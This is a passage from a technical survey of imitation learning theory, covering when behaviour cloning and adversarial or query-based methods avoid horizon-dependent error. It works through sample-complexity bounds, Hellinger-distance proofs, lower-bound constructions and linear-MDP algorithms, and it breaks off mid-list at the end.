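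This is possible because the transitions are nearly deterministic. If the expert and the environment are both deterministic, a complete demonstration contains every state the expert would visit from that starting state. The cloned policy can then make mistakes only from starting states missing from the demonstrations, and the tabular bound for cloning falls from SH²/N to SH/N. The MuJoCo tasks also start from a narrow range of states.

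Many earlier comparisons had used subsampled demonstrations, which keep only some of the steps. This puts cloning at a disadvantage because it has no data in some states it is certain to visit. Adversarial methods can fill these gaps by the mechanism described above. In one experiment, *Rethinking ValueDice* used ten demonstrations with a subsampling rate of 20. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), an adversarial method, still worked, but ValueDICE did not, although it also matches occupancies. The paper attributes the failure to unstable optimisation.

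Published results for cloning therefore vary widely. In *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019), which introduced ValueDICE, cloning usually failed with one demonstration but recovered the expert's performance with ten. In the TV-AIL paper, cloning with ten demonstrations lost 44% of the expert's return on Hopper. Xu and colleagues followed the cloning implementation from *Rethinking ValueDice* but do not say whether they subsampled the demonstrations. The Hopper comparison is good evidence that TV-AIL can learn from one demonstration, but weaker evidence that cloning cannot. The tabular comparison does not have this problem, because its transitions are random.

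### Rewards for staying alive

Some adversarial methods may also do well on such tasks for a simpler reason. *DERAIL* (2020) notes that many implementations wrongly assign a value of zero to the state in which an episode ends. If the learned rewards are positive everywhere else, the learner gains by prolonging the episode, whatever the demonstrations contain. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias. Negative rewards instead encourage the learner to end the episode.

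In a task where falling ends the episode, survival bias can make a method look better than it is. *DERAIL* includes two small tests for this bias. In both, the learner can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so a method that always prolongs episodes does well on the first and badly on the second.

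Survival bias is unlikely to explain the TV-AIL results on Hopper. The implementation builds on DAC, which was designed to remove this bias. As *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes, DAC adds an absorbing state after the end of each episode and learns a reward for it. The absorbing state also brings the implementation closer to the theory, in which a learner in the bad state adds to its matching loss at every remaining step. Staying upright would not be enough to come within 33 points of the expert's 3,202, since Hopper also rewards forward speed.

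### Learned transitions and other tasks

The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues proves horizon-free bounds for a learner that must learn the transitions, without requiring permanent bad states. But these bounds are horizon-free in the other sense, where the total reward is at most 1. The number of demonstrations depends partly on how much the expert's return varies between episodes under the least favourable candidate reward. Even without this variation, the bound contains a term of order log|R|/ε, where |R| is the size of the class of reward functions. For dense rewards this term becomes H log|R|/ε, so the result does not reproduce TV-AIL's constant gap.

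The experiments in the same paper also show that adversarial methods do not always match the expert. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot with many joints, the expert scored 5,885 on average, GAIL 1,614 and cloning 343. Li and colleagues' model-based method reached 5,816. If all the methods had the same demonstrations, GAIL's shortfall came from its optimisation or its use of the environment, not from a lack of expert data.

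One way to get horizon independence is to assume that bad states are permanent and that the learner knows the transitions. Foster and colleagues get it for behavior cloning itself without either assumption.

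## Behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss

Foster and colleagues analyse the form of behaviour cloning that most people use in practice. It searches a policy class Π for the policy with the smallest logarithmic loss,

Σ log(1/π_h(a_h | s_h)), summed over all steps of all N demonstrations.

A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1 at that step, while one that gives it a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Language models train on the same loss, with the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action.

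The resulting bound holds in any environment, as long as the policy class contains the expert's policy. If the size of the class doesn't change with the horizon H, the bound is independent of H when the total reward is at most a fixed R, and linear in H when rewards are dense.

### Fitting a distribution over whole episodes

Under a policy π, an episode τ has the probability

P^π(τ) = P(s_1) · π_1(a_1 | s_1) · P_1(s_2 | s_1, a_1) · π_2(a_2 | s_2) · …

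The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The transition terms in the sum are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy has the highest likelihood. Minimising the log loss is therefore the same as maximum likelihood estimation over whole episodes, and the learner can do it without knowing the transitions.

Foster and colleagues measure the quality of this fit by the squared Hellinger distance,

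D²(π, π') = Σ (√P^π(τ) − √P^π'(τ))², summed over all possible episodes τ.

It is 0 if the two policies produce the same distribution and 2 if no episode can occur under both. Two examples with a single decision illustrate how it behaves:

- The expert always takes the same action, and the learner takes a different one 1% of the time. The squared distance is 0.01.
- The expert chooses each of two actions half the time, and the learner chooses them 51% and 49% of the time. The squared distance is 0.0001.

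The learner's probabilities are off by one percentage point in both cases, but the distance is 100 times smaller in the second. Any probability the learner gives to an action the expert never takes adds to the distance in full, whereas a small shift in the frequencies of actions the expert does take adds only in proportion to its square. This is why the rate is 1/N for deterministic experts and 1/√N for stochastic ones.

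With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy with the smallest log loss satisfies

D²(π, π_E) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N.

The proof compares each candidate with the expert's own policy.

1. Take a candidate π and divide the likelihood it gives the data by the likelihood under the expert's policy. Averaged over datasets, the square root of this ratio is (1 − D²/2)^N, which is at most e^(−ND²/2).
2. By Markov's inequality, the probability that π makes the data at least as likely as the expert's policy does is also at most e^(−ND²/2).
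3. If D² is larger than 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N, this probability is below δ/|Π|. There are at most |Π| such distant candidates, so the chance that any of them equals or beats the expert's likelihood is below δ.
4. The expert's policy is in the class, so the winning policy has at least the expert's likelihood. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is therefore not one of the distant candidates.

The horizon does not appear, because a demonstration counts as one observation however many steps it has.

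### From the distance to the imitation gap

For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 4R · D²(π, π_E).

Suppose we run one policy and, at every state it reaches, also draw an action from the other policy without executing it. The key quantity in the proof is the probability ρ that the two actions differ at one or more steps of the episode.

**Symmetry.** The probability that a particular episode occurs and the two policies agree throughout is

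P(s_1) · π_1(a_1 | s_1) · π'_1(a_1 | s_1) · P_1(s_2 | s_1, a_1) · …

Swapping π and π' leaves this product unchanged. Summing it over all episodes gives the probability of complete agreement, which is therefore the same whichever policy chooses the actions. So ρ has the same value on the expert's states as on the learner's. The per-step error rate can differ between the two, because a policy that errs once on the expert's path may err at every later step on its own path. ρ counts each episode only once, so errors after the first disagreement do not increase it.

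Episodes with complete agreement are equally likely under both policies and earn the same reward. The expert can earn more only in the remaining episodes, which have probability ρ and earn at most R each. The gap in expected reward is therefore at most Rρ.

An episode τ in which the learner disagrees with a deterministic expert has probability zero under the expert, so it contributes (√P^π(τ) − 0)² = P^π(τ) to the squared Hellinger distance D². These contributions add up to ρ, the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert during an episode, so ρ is at most D².

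Together, these steps give a gap of at most R · D². The published proof goes through a different distance and gets a weaker bound, 4R · D². Combining that weaker bound with the bound on D² gives the guarantee from the first section, a gap of at most 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/N.

A small Hellinger distance from the expert's distribution over episodes is also necessary if the learner must do well under every reward function with total at most R, including those that depend on the whole history of the episode. For any two policies in any environment, Foster and colleagues construct such a reward function under which the gap is at least R · D²/6.

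### Why the quadratic bound was too pessimistic

The classical argument also has two steps. A supervised learning guarantee bounds the error rate e on the expert's states by about log(|Π|/δ)/N, and Ross and Bagnell's theorem then bounds the gap by RHe. Foster and colleagues point out that each step is tight by itself. Even with only two candidate policies, longer episodes need not reduce the error rate, because the steps of one episode are not independent observations.

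But the two worst cases cannot occur together. Suppose H and R are both 100 and the learned policy disagrees with the expert in one of every 1,000 expert episodes. Then ρ is 0.001 and the gap is at most 0.1.

| Disagreements in the bad episode | Error rate e | Classical bound RHe | Bound Rρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 |
| At one step | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The supervised bound is tight in the first row, where e is as large as ρ, but the conversion to a gap can be tight in the second row, where e is 100 times smaller. Multiplying the two worst cases produces a factor of H that does not occur in any single problem.

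Minimising the number of mistakes on the demonstrations also gives this improvement if the expert and all the candidates are deterministic, because the learner will find a policy that makes none. The elimination argument from the first section then bounds ρ by log(|Π|/δ)/N, so the gap is at most R log(|Π|/δ)/N. For stationary policies in the running example, about 1,700 demonstrations are enough.

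Foster and colleagues argue that minimising the number of mistakes is sensitive to small optimisation errors. If the learner gets within ε of the smallest average number of mistakes per step, the gap can still be as large as RHε, whereas an excess of ε in the log loss raises the bound by only about Rε. But part of this contrast comes from the units, because they average the mistakes over the steps of an episode while summing the log loss. An excess of ε per step is Hε per episode under either loss. The more important advantages of log loss are that it works for policies that randomise and is much easier to minimise with a neural network.

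### Parameter sharing

The bound can still depend on the horizon through the size of the policy class. If policies use a separate rule at each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H, and the bound for dense rewards is again quadratic in H, consistent with the lower bound by Rajaraman and colleagues.

With δ = 0.05, the bound 8H log(2|Π|/δ)/N requires about 1.1 million demonstrations for time-dependent policies in the running example and 14,000 for stationary ones. The earlier tabular analysis needed 89,000, because it bounded the expected gap and used the structure of the table. The general theorem has the same dependence on the horizon but larger constants.

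A policy can change over time without separate parameters for each step. Foster and colleagues give the example of linear softmax policies, where π_h(a | s) is proportional to exp(φ_h(s, a) · θ). The features φ_h may differ between steps, but all steps share the d parameters in θ. The squared Hellinger distance is of order d log(BHN/δ)/N for these policies, where B bounds the size of the features and parameters.

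The logarithm of H comes from replacing an infinite class by a finite one. Small errors in the log-probability at each step can add up over the episode, so the approximation has to be H times finer. For classes with a fixed number of parameters, this usually adds only a logarithmic factor. For richer classes the factor can be a power of H, and the best possible dependence on H is not known.

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, also uses the same weights at every position in a text. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the length of the answer affects the bound only through the Hellinger distance. Foster and colleagues therefore expect that the compounding errors seen in language models come from difficulty in making this distance small, for instance because of the architecture, data or optimisation, rather than from next-token prediction itself.

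Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, make the same point about parameter sharing and apply it to an environment whose transitions have changed. Their learner has full demonstrations from the old environment but only recordings of the expert's states in the new one, and it may stop at any time. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as that policy disagrees with any of a small set of others that also fit them. Checking whole episodes requires on the order of log|Π|/ε² demonstrations when the total cost is bounded, with no explicit factor of H. Checking each step separately would add a factor of H².

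### A limit that applies even with expert queries

Foster and colleagues prove that linear growth with dense rewards is unavoidable, using an example with only two states, two actions and two candidate expert policies. Each episode starts in a rare state with a small probability p and otherwise in a common state, and it never leaves its starting state, whatever the learner does. The two candidates act alike in the common state, but in the rare state one always takes action a and the other always takes b. The learner earns a reward of 1 for each step in the rare state on which it takes the expert's action, and nothing otherwise.

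Suppose p = 1/(N + 1), which makes the arithmetic simpler than the value in the published proof. All N demonstrations miss the rare state with a probability of more than 36%. The learner then has no information about which expert it is imitating, and on average it loses half the reward in the rare state. For at least one of the two experts, the expected gap is therefore at least about

(1/(N + 1)) · 0.36 · H/2 = 0.18H/(N + 1).

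A mistake reduces the reward by one unit and has no later consequences, so μ = 1. Expert queries don't help, even though this is the easiest case for methods that rely on recovery. The learner cannot choose to visit the rare state, and both experts give the same answers about the common state. Knowing the transitions doesn't help either.

In the running example, the same construction with 19 rare states gives a lower bound of about 350 demonstrations for stationary policies to reach a gap of 1. The elimination argument gives a figure of 1,700, and the general theorem gives 14,000.

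Most of the expert's answers in this problem are arguably wasted, since a learner could ask only in the rare state. Foster and colleagues therefore also consider a setting that counts only the episodes in which the learner asks a question. Their problem for this setting has m equally likely starting states. The expert either takes action a in all of them or takes b in exactly one, and the learner doesn't know which. A learner that asks questions in fewer than a certain constant fraction of m episodes still has a gap of order H/m. Cloning comes within a logarithmic factor of this gap.

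The saving that Li and Zhang proved for Stagger depends on counting each expert answer separately. In the two-state problem, a fully labelled episode in the rare state contains the same answer H times, but a learner that requests answers one at a time needs to request it only once.

### Where queries still help

The lower bound implies that no method improves on cloning for every policy class, but queries can help with particular classes. Foster and colleagues show this benefit with LogLossDagger, a version of DAgger that learns a separate rule for each step.

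1. For each step h, the learner keeps a weight on every rule in Π_h, the set of rules available at that step. All the weights are equal at the start.
2. It runs an episode, choosing each action according to the weighted average of the rules for that step.
3. The expert gives its own action for each state the learner reached. The learner multiplies the weight of each rule by the probability that the rule gave to this action.
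4. After n episodes, the learner picks one of the n policies it has used at random.

For a deterministic expert, the gap is at most of order

μ · Σ log(|Π_h|H/δ)/n, summed over all steps h.

If the steps share no parameters, the sum of log|Π_h| over all steps h is log|Π|. The bound is then the same as for cloning with μ in place of R, apart from a logarithmic term.

If the steps share parameters, each Π_h can be as large as Π, and the sum becomes H log|Π|. With dense rewards and μ = 1, LogLossDagger's bound is then no better than the one for cloning. Foster and colleagues consider parameter sharing the more relevant case because almost all practical imitation learning uses it.

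Queries can also help if the learner explores deliberately. Foster and colleagues add a third state and a third action, c, to the two-state problem. Taking c in the common state leads to the new state, where the expert would take the same action as in the rare state. The learner can therefore identify which expert it is imitating with a single query there. It needs on the order of log(1/δ) episodes, regardless of their length, and then has a gap of zero under any reward function.

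The new state never appears in demonstrations, because the expert never takes c. DAgger doesn't reach it either, because it follows mixtures of the candidate policies, none of which takes c. Both methods still have a gap of order H/N. The example is artificial, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge, and it requires an expert that can answer queries about a state it would never visit. But it shows that DAgger doesn't get all the benefit that expert queries can provide.

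The same paper has examples in which queries help because the expert's policy is hard to represent, even over two steps.

**Noisy demonstrations.** The horizon-free bound also assumes that the demonstrations come from the policy the learner wants to match. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* studies an expert whose actions are replaced by noise with probability η at each step, while the learner must match the noise-free expert. The number of demonstrations needed can then grow exponentially with the horizon H, roughly like (1 − η)^(−H), even if the learner knows the noise distribution. With η = 0.05 and H = 100, only about one demonstration in 170 contains no noise. If a single wrong action diverts the episode, only these demonstrations show what the expert would do near the end.

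Querying the expert avoids the exponential growth, because the learner can run its own policy without noise, reach the late states, and ask the noisy expert about them. If the total reward is at most 1, on the order of H² log|Π|/(ε²(1 − η)²) episodes are enough. In experiments on modular addition and school-level maths problems, the paper's online method did much better than cloning when the expert was noisy and about as well when it was not.

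### Stochastic experts

If the expert randomises, the probability of disagreement is no longer useful, because two independent draws from the expert's own policy may differ. Foster and colleagues instead use a measure of how much the expert's random choices affect its return:

σ² = Σ E[ (V_h(s_h) − Q_h(s_h, a_h))² ], summed over all steps h,

where V and Q are the expert's value functions and the expert chooses the actions. This variance is zero for a deterministic expert, and also for one that randomises only between equally good actions. It is never more than the variance of the expert's total reward, and therefore never more than R².

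With probability at least 1 − δ, log-loss cloning has a gap of at most order

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/N) + R log(N) log(|Π|/δ)/N.

The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, by which the gap equals the expected sum of V_h − Q_h along the learner's episodes. Along the expert's episodes, this sum has mean zero and variance σ². If the learner's distribution over episodes is close to the expert's in Hellinger distance, the mean of the sum along the learner's episodes must also be close to zero.

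The sum might be very large in a few of the learner's episodes, although in the expert's episodes it rarely exceeds R by more than a logarithmic factor, whatever the horizon. The proof therefore stops adding terms once the sum gets much larger than R, and counts at most R for each episode where this happens. Without this step, the second part of the bound would contain an extra factor of H in some problems.

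The result is horizon-free when the total reward is at most 1. For dense rewards, σ can be as large as H, which gives the gap of order H√(log|Π|/N) from the first section.

Many experts have a much smaller variance. Suppose that no single action raises or lowers the expected return by more than μ̃ if the expert takes over afterwards. Then σ² is at most μ̃²H. With μ̃ = 1, the running example needs a few thousand demonstrations instead of 140,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Unlike the recoverability parameter μ, μ̃ must also cover actions that are better than the expert's. Whether μ would be enough is an open question.

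### Why the slower rate is unavoidable

The 1/√N rate comes from the difficulty of estimating a frequency. In the lower-bound construction by Foster and colleagues, the expert chooses between a and b every K steps, and each choice determines the state until the next choice. The expert slightly prefers one option, choosing it with probability 1/2 + Δ. Only one of the two resulting states gives a reward, of 1 per step, and the learner doesn't know which.

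N demonstrations contain NH/K choices. A preference smaller than about √(K/(NH)) is hard to tell apart from chance, so the learner may get its direction wrong. Choosing action a too often or too rarely by Δ changes the return by ΔH, which is about √(HK/N). The variance σ² is at most HK, so the gap is of order √(σ²/N), as in the upper bound. For some expert and reward, the gap is this large with probability at least 1/8. Querying the expert doesn't help, because each answer is just another random choice.

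The gap is of order H/√N if there is only one choice per episode (K = H), but only √(H/N) if there is a choice at every step, because each episode then contains more data and chance variations partly cancel.

The variance matters in individual problems as well as in the worst case. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound for every expert in tasks such as text generation, where the state is the sequence of earlier actions. Once N is large enough, any expert has a close alternative that an offline learner cannot reliably distinguish from it. For one of the two, under either a given reward function or its negative, the gap is at least of order √(σ²/N) with probability at least one in four.

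This is consistent with the faster log(N)/N rate that Rajaraman and colleagues proved for tabular problems, because that rate applies only to the average over datasets, in which gains and losses cancel.

The cancellation can fail if the policy class is restricted. Suppose the learner must choose between the construction's two candidate policies, which take action a with probabilities 1/2 + Δ and 1/2 − Δ. If the expert is the first policy, the learner either matches it or takes a too rarely. If a is rewarded, every error then lowers the learner's return, and with Δ of order 1/√N even the average gap is of order H/√N. Foster and colleagues likewise believe that the faster average rate is specific to tabular problems and unlikely to hold for general policy classes.

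### Experiments with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested the horizon-free prediction on four tasks. The expert was always a neural network, and the learner had the same architecture but started from random weights, so the learner's policy class contained the expert. They varied the horizon and the number of demonstrations, and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return was at most 1. A constant gap between the expert's and learner's returns therefore means a constant share of the expert's return.

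| Task | What the policy does | Gap as the horizon grew |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Controls the joints of a simulated walking figure | About constant |
| Beamrider | Plays an Atari game from screen images | Constant or slightly smaller |
| Car | Changes lanes to avoid obstacles and reach a goal | Slightly larger |
| Dyck | Closes open brackets of three types in the right order | Larger |

For Walker2d and Beamrider, the horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps. Both experts normally randomise, but the demonstrations used the mean action in Walker2d and the most likely action in Beamrider, to match the theory for deterministic experts. Lengthening these episodes gives the learner more state-action pairs per demonstration without making the expert's policy more complicated. Foster and colleagues suggest that the extra data explains the improvement on Beamrider. The improvement is consistent with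 the theorem, which gives only an upper bound.

In the Dyck task, a small transformer received a sequence of brackets and had to complete it correctly in exactly H symbols. The reward was 1 for a valid sequence and 0 otherwise. The gap increased with H even though the network shared its parameters across positions. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the norms of the expert's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product rose with the horizon for Dyck but much less for Car, where the gap also grew less.

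This explanation is plausible but hard to test. The architecture was the same at every horizon, so the policy class did not grow as measured by the number of parameters. The result fits the theory only if the relevant size of the class depends on the weights, and the experiment doesn't establish that the product of norms measures that size correctly. Parameter sharing alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a neural network will have a constant gap.

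The Walker2d result is compatible with the Hopper experiments in the previous section, where cloning's losses rose steeply with the horizon. Those experiments used a single demonstration, and with N = 1 the bound 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/N is larger than the largest possible gap, so it allows any loss at any horizon.

The experiments do not show that log loss performs better than the older squared-error loss. Policies trained with the two losses performed about equally well on Walker2d and Car. On Walker2d, this may be because the policy's actions follow a normal distribution, for which the two losses are nearly the same. On Atari, training with squared error failed even with 500 demonstrations, but Foster and colleagues suspect that numerical problems or poorly chosen settings caused the failure.

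The losses did differ in how well they predicted performance. In one training run on Walker2d with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps, the log loss on held-out demonstrations closely tracked the policy's reward. With squared error, policies with almost the same held-out loss could earn quite different rewards. The estimated Hellinger distance to the expert predicted the reward well in both cases.

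## Linear policies and linear dynamics

The tabular bounds grow with the number of states S, so they are useless for a robot that sees camera images, which may never repeat. The simplest remedy is to describe each state-action pair by d known numbers, its feature vector φ(s, a), and to assume that the expert's policy or the environment's dynamics are linear in these features. Either assumption can replace S with d in the bounds, but some of the tabular guarantees then need extra conditions.

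### Linear experts

A linear expert gives each action a score, which is a weighted sum of its features, and takes the action with the highest score:

π_E(s) = the action a that maximises θ_h · φ_h(s, a).

The learner knows the features but not the weights θ_h. An optimal expert has this form if its Q function is linear in the features. Any deterministic expert in a tabular problem with two actions also has this form, because one weight per state is enough and its sign determines the action. The running example therefore has d = 20.

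In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman and colleagues show that cloning a linear expert has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a gap of at most order

H²(d + log(1/δ)) log(N)/N.

Apart from the logarithms, this is the tabular bound with d in place of S, and the state space may be infinite. If the expert uses the same weights at every step, the H² in the bound becomes H. The second result implies the first, because separate weights for each step can be stacked into one vector of length dH, with features that are zero outside the current step's block.

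### Knowing where the classifier is right

With known transitions, Mimic-MD reduces the dependence on the horizon from H² to H^(3/2) in the tabular setting by simulating the expert in recorded states. In a continuous state space, an episode may never return to a recorded state, so the simulation would stop immediately. A linear learner can infer the expert's action in new states, but it can simulate the expert only where the inferred action is certain to be correct.

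Rajaraman and colleagues call this problem confidence-set linear classification. The learner receives N labelled examples and must return a classifier and a set of inputs on which that classifier is guaranteed to agree with the expert. The learner's loss is the probability that a new input falls outside the set.

In the tabular case, finding this set takes no extra work because it is the set of recorded states. The loss is the missing mass, which is of order S/N.

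Suppose a linear expert with parameter vector θ chooses between two actions, and let z be the first action's feature vector minus the second's in a given state. The expert takes the first action if θ · z is positive and the second if it is negative. If we reverse the sign of z wherever the expert took the second action, every z in the demonstrations must have a nonnegative inner product with θ.

For example, let d = 2, and suppose three demonstrated differences point at 30°, 80° and 140°. The weight vector θ must lie within 90° of all three, so it points between 50° and 120°. For any difference between 30° and 140°, or in the opposite range from 210° to 320°, all these candidates give the same action. At 15° they do not, because a θ at 60° gives the first action and a θ at 110° gives the second. The learner can therefore certify its answer on 220 of the 360 degrees.

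In general, the learner can be certain exactly when z or −z is a sum of demonstrated differences with nonnegative weights. If the directions are uniform on the circle, the learner is uncertain about an average share of 2/(N + 1) of them. For uniform directions on a sphere in d dimensions, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the smallest possible loss is of order d^(3/2)/N for large N, up to factors logarithmic in d. An ordinary linear classifier has an error of only about d/N, so requiring certainty increases the error by a factor of roughly √d.

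### From certified inputs to an imitation gap

The linear version of Mimic-MD uses the certified sets in place of the recorded states. It also assumes the reward is linear in the features, so the learner has to estimate only d averages per step from the held-out data instead of the frequency of every state.

Let ℓ be the classification loss, averaged over the steps. An episode leaves the certified sets with probability at most Hℓ, so the d averages at any step have a total error of about √(d/N) · √(Hℓ). Adding up the H steps gives

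expected gap ≤ order of H^(3/2) · √(dℓ/N).

If ℓ is of order d/N, as in the tabular case, the gap is of order H^(3/2)d/N. With the rate for the sphere, the gap is of order H^(3/2)d^(5/4)/N. For d = 20, H = 100 and a target gap of 1, these formulas give 20,000 and 42,000 demonstrations, compared with 200,000 for cloning.

Rajaraman and colleagues conjecture that the loss is of order d^(3/2)/N beyond the uniform case. An example in three dimensions shows that this can't be true for every distribution of inputs. Let the differences be z = (cos t, sin t, 1) for a random angle t, and let the expert always take the first action. For any angle t_0 that the demonstrations miss, the weights (−cos t_0, −sin t_0, c), with c just below 1, choose the second action at t_0 and the first at every demonstrated angle. The learner can therefore be certain of the expert's action only at angles it has already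 seen, so the loss stays at 1 however many demonstrations it has. Cloning keeps its guarantee here because that guarantee doesn't require the learner to be certain of the expert's action.

The improvement to H^(3/2) therefore depends on how the expert's states are distributed, unlike in the tabular setting. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy et al., 2022) also bounds the gap for linear experts with linear rewards, but replaces the certified set with a margin condition and a classification method with guaranteed accuracy.

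### Two kinds of linear environment

The alternative is to leave the expert unrestricted and make the environment linear. In a linear MDP, the transitions and rewards satisfy

P_h(s' | s, a) = φ(s, a) · m_h(s') and r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w_h,

where the learner knows φ but not m_h or w_h. The average of any function V of the next state is then linear in φ(s, a) too. The learner can estimate its d coefficients by regression and predict the result of an action in a state it has never visited, without having to learn the whole function m_h.

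In a linear mixture MDP, the features also describe the next state:

P_h(s' | s, a) = φ(s, a, s') · θ_h.

Here θ_h contains d unknown numbers. For example, the true environment might be a mixture of d known simulators with weights θ_h. Any tabular MDP is a linear MDP with d = SA and a linear mixture MDP with d = S²A. In the running example, these dimensions are 40 and 800.

### How a bonus drives exploration

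In *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave an algorithm, called OGAIL in later comparisons, for linear mixture MDPs. In *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions*, Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024) introduced two algorithms for linear MDPs, BRIG for problems with a fixed horizon and ILARL for discounted problems. In a discounted problem, an episode has no fixed end and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

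Like OAL, the tabular method of Shani and colleagues, all three algorithms alternate between improving a policy and updating an invented reward. Their update raises the reward weights of features that are more common in the demonstrations than in the learner's episodes.

Each algorithm predicts the results of actions by regression and, again like OAL, gives uncertain actions a bonus. In BRIG, the size of this bonus is

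β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all pairs visited at that step.

In the tabular case, each state-action pair has its own feature, and the bonus after n visits is β/√(1 + n). When pairs share features, a pair the learner has never visited can still have a small bonus if its features resemble those of pairs it has visited often.

With the right β, the estimate plus the bonus is at least the true value with high probability, so the chosen policy looks at least as good as the expert's under the current reward. If it is actually worse, its shortfall is at most about twice the sum of the bonuses along its path, and visiting the state-action pairs on that path shrinks their bonuses.

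This argument also gives the number of episodes BRIG needs. At each step, the bonuses collected over K episodes add up to at most order β√(dK), and β is of order dH. Summing over H steps and dividing by K gives an average shortfall of order H²√(d³/K), so reducing it to ε takes about H⁴d³/ε² episodes.

PPIL, an earlier method for linear MDPs, assumed that every policy the learner tried would visit all feature directions often enough, instead of using an exploration bonus. A deterministic policy in a tabular MDP easily violates this assumption.

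### Why the order of moves matters

ILARL updates the policy before the next reward is available, so the policy has to change gradually. It also keeps each policy fixed while collecting a batch of data, and evaluates the policy on that batch alone. Its average error falls as K^(−1/4), which leads to the 1/ε⁴ factor in the interaction complexity.

BRIG updates the reward first, so it can use all its past data to compute the best response to a known reward. Its error falls like 1/√K. ILARL would need on the order of H⁶d³ log(A)/ε⁴ episodes on a problem with a fixed horizon. Viano and colleagues could not extend BRIG's approach to discounted problems, because their analysis of those problems requires successive policies to be similar.

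*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) presents an algorithm, FRA-IL, that achieves a 1/ε² rate in discounted problems. Besides the bonus, its model has an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. Actions with uncertain results lead there with some probability, which keeps the value estimates bounded without cutting them off at a maximum. The resulting policies have a simple form, and the learner can safely reuse old data.

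### Both costs on one scale

Liu and colleagues allow rewards of up to √d per step. The conference version of their paper, *Learning from Demonstration* (2022), gives a bound of order √(H⁴d³/K) + √(H³d²/N) on the average gap. Dividing this bound by √d puts it on the same scale as those of the other methods. In the table, rewards are at most 1 in absolute value per step, the reward weights have length at most 1, and H is the effective horizon when rewards are discounted. The last two columns use d = 20, H = 100 and ε = 1, and omit constants and logarithms.

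| Method | Environment | Demonstrations | Episodes | Demonstrations, example | Episodes, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAIL | Linear mixture | H³d/ε² | H⁴d²/ε² | 20 million | 40 billion |
| BRIG | Linear MDP | H²d/ε² | H⁴d³/ε² | 200,000 | 800 billion |
| ILARL | Discounted linear MDP | H²d/ε² | H⁸d³/ε⁴ | 200,000 | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| FRA-IL | Discounted linear MDP | H²/ε² | H^(9/2)d³/ε² | 10,000 | 8 trillion |

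ILARL's theorem is stated in single state-action pairs. The learner obtains each pair by running its policy and stopping at a random time, so each pair is counted as one episode in the table. FRA-IL's demonstrations are also single samples, drawn from the expert's occupancy.

At a million simulated steps per second, BRIG's 800 billion episodes would take about two and a half years. These are worst-case guarantees, and Viano and colleagues got more encouraging results in experiments. In a continuous gridworld where the expert acted at random half the time, ILARL matched the expert's return from one demonstration and needed fewer episodes than PPIL, GAIL and three other methods.

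Liu and colleagues also study a learner that can't run episodes but has recordings of other, non-expert behaviour. Because it can't test whether an unfamiliar action is good, it subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, whereas OGAIL adds a bonus. If the recordings cover enough of the environment, on the order of H⁴d²/ε² of them can replace the interaction.

### Where the 1/ε² in demonstrations comes from

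With linear rewards, the expert's return is the sum over steps of w_h · E[φ(s_h, a_h)]. The learner therefore needs only the expert's expected features at each step, which all four methods estimate by averaging over the demonstrations. The error of this estimate shrinks like 1/√N, as in plain occupancy matching, even for a deterministic expert.

The methods differ in the demonstrations column mostly because of their proofs. Viano and colleagues control the error of the average with a bound that grows with d, while Moulin and colleagues bound the length of the whole error vector with an inequality that doesn't depend on d. That inequality also applies to the averages in OGAIL. However, the number of samples can still depend on the dimension through the rewards. If the reward weights have length up to W, FRA-IL needs W²H²/ε² samples, and W² must be as large as SA to include every tabular reward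 between 0 and 1.

For a deterministic linear expert, cloning needs on the order of H²d/ε demonstrations and no episodes, so BRIG has the better guarantee only when ε exceeds 1. BRIG is more useful when the environment is simple but the expert's policy is complicated or random. Viano and colleagues compared their methods with an older cloning bound, H⁴ log|Π|/ε², and concluded that theirs were preferable whenever |Π| is at least exp(d/H²), which is true of practically any class in the example. Under the newer bound by Foster and colleagues, H² log|Π|/ε², BRIG needs fewer demonstrations than cloning only if log|Π| exceeds d.

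In the tabular setting, knowing the transitions or running episodes in the environment can give a better estimate of a deterministic expert's occupancy than simply averaging over the demonstrations. Viano and colleagues leave open whether the same is possible for stochastic experts in linear MDPs.

### When the expert's actions are hidden

FRA-IL doesn't need the expert's actions. It uses only the features that determine the reward, which may depend on the state alone. For instance, a video of someone driving shows how the car moves but not what the driver does with the pedals. Moulin and colleagues prove two lower bounds for this setting using problems with two states, one with a high reward and one with a lower reward.

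**Environment episodes.** In the good state, one of the A actions makes the learner slightly more likely to stay there, and the expert always takes that action. Even if the learner knows the expert's average features exactly, it knows only which state is good, so it has to try all the actions to find the right one.

1. An advantage of x in the probability of staying changes the return by order x/(1 − γ)². A gap of ε therefore corresponds to an x of about ε(1 − γ)².
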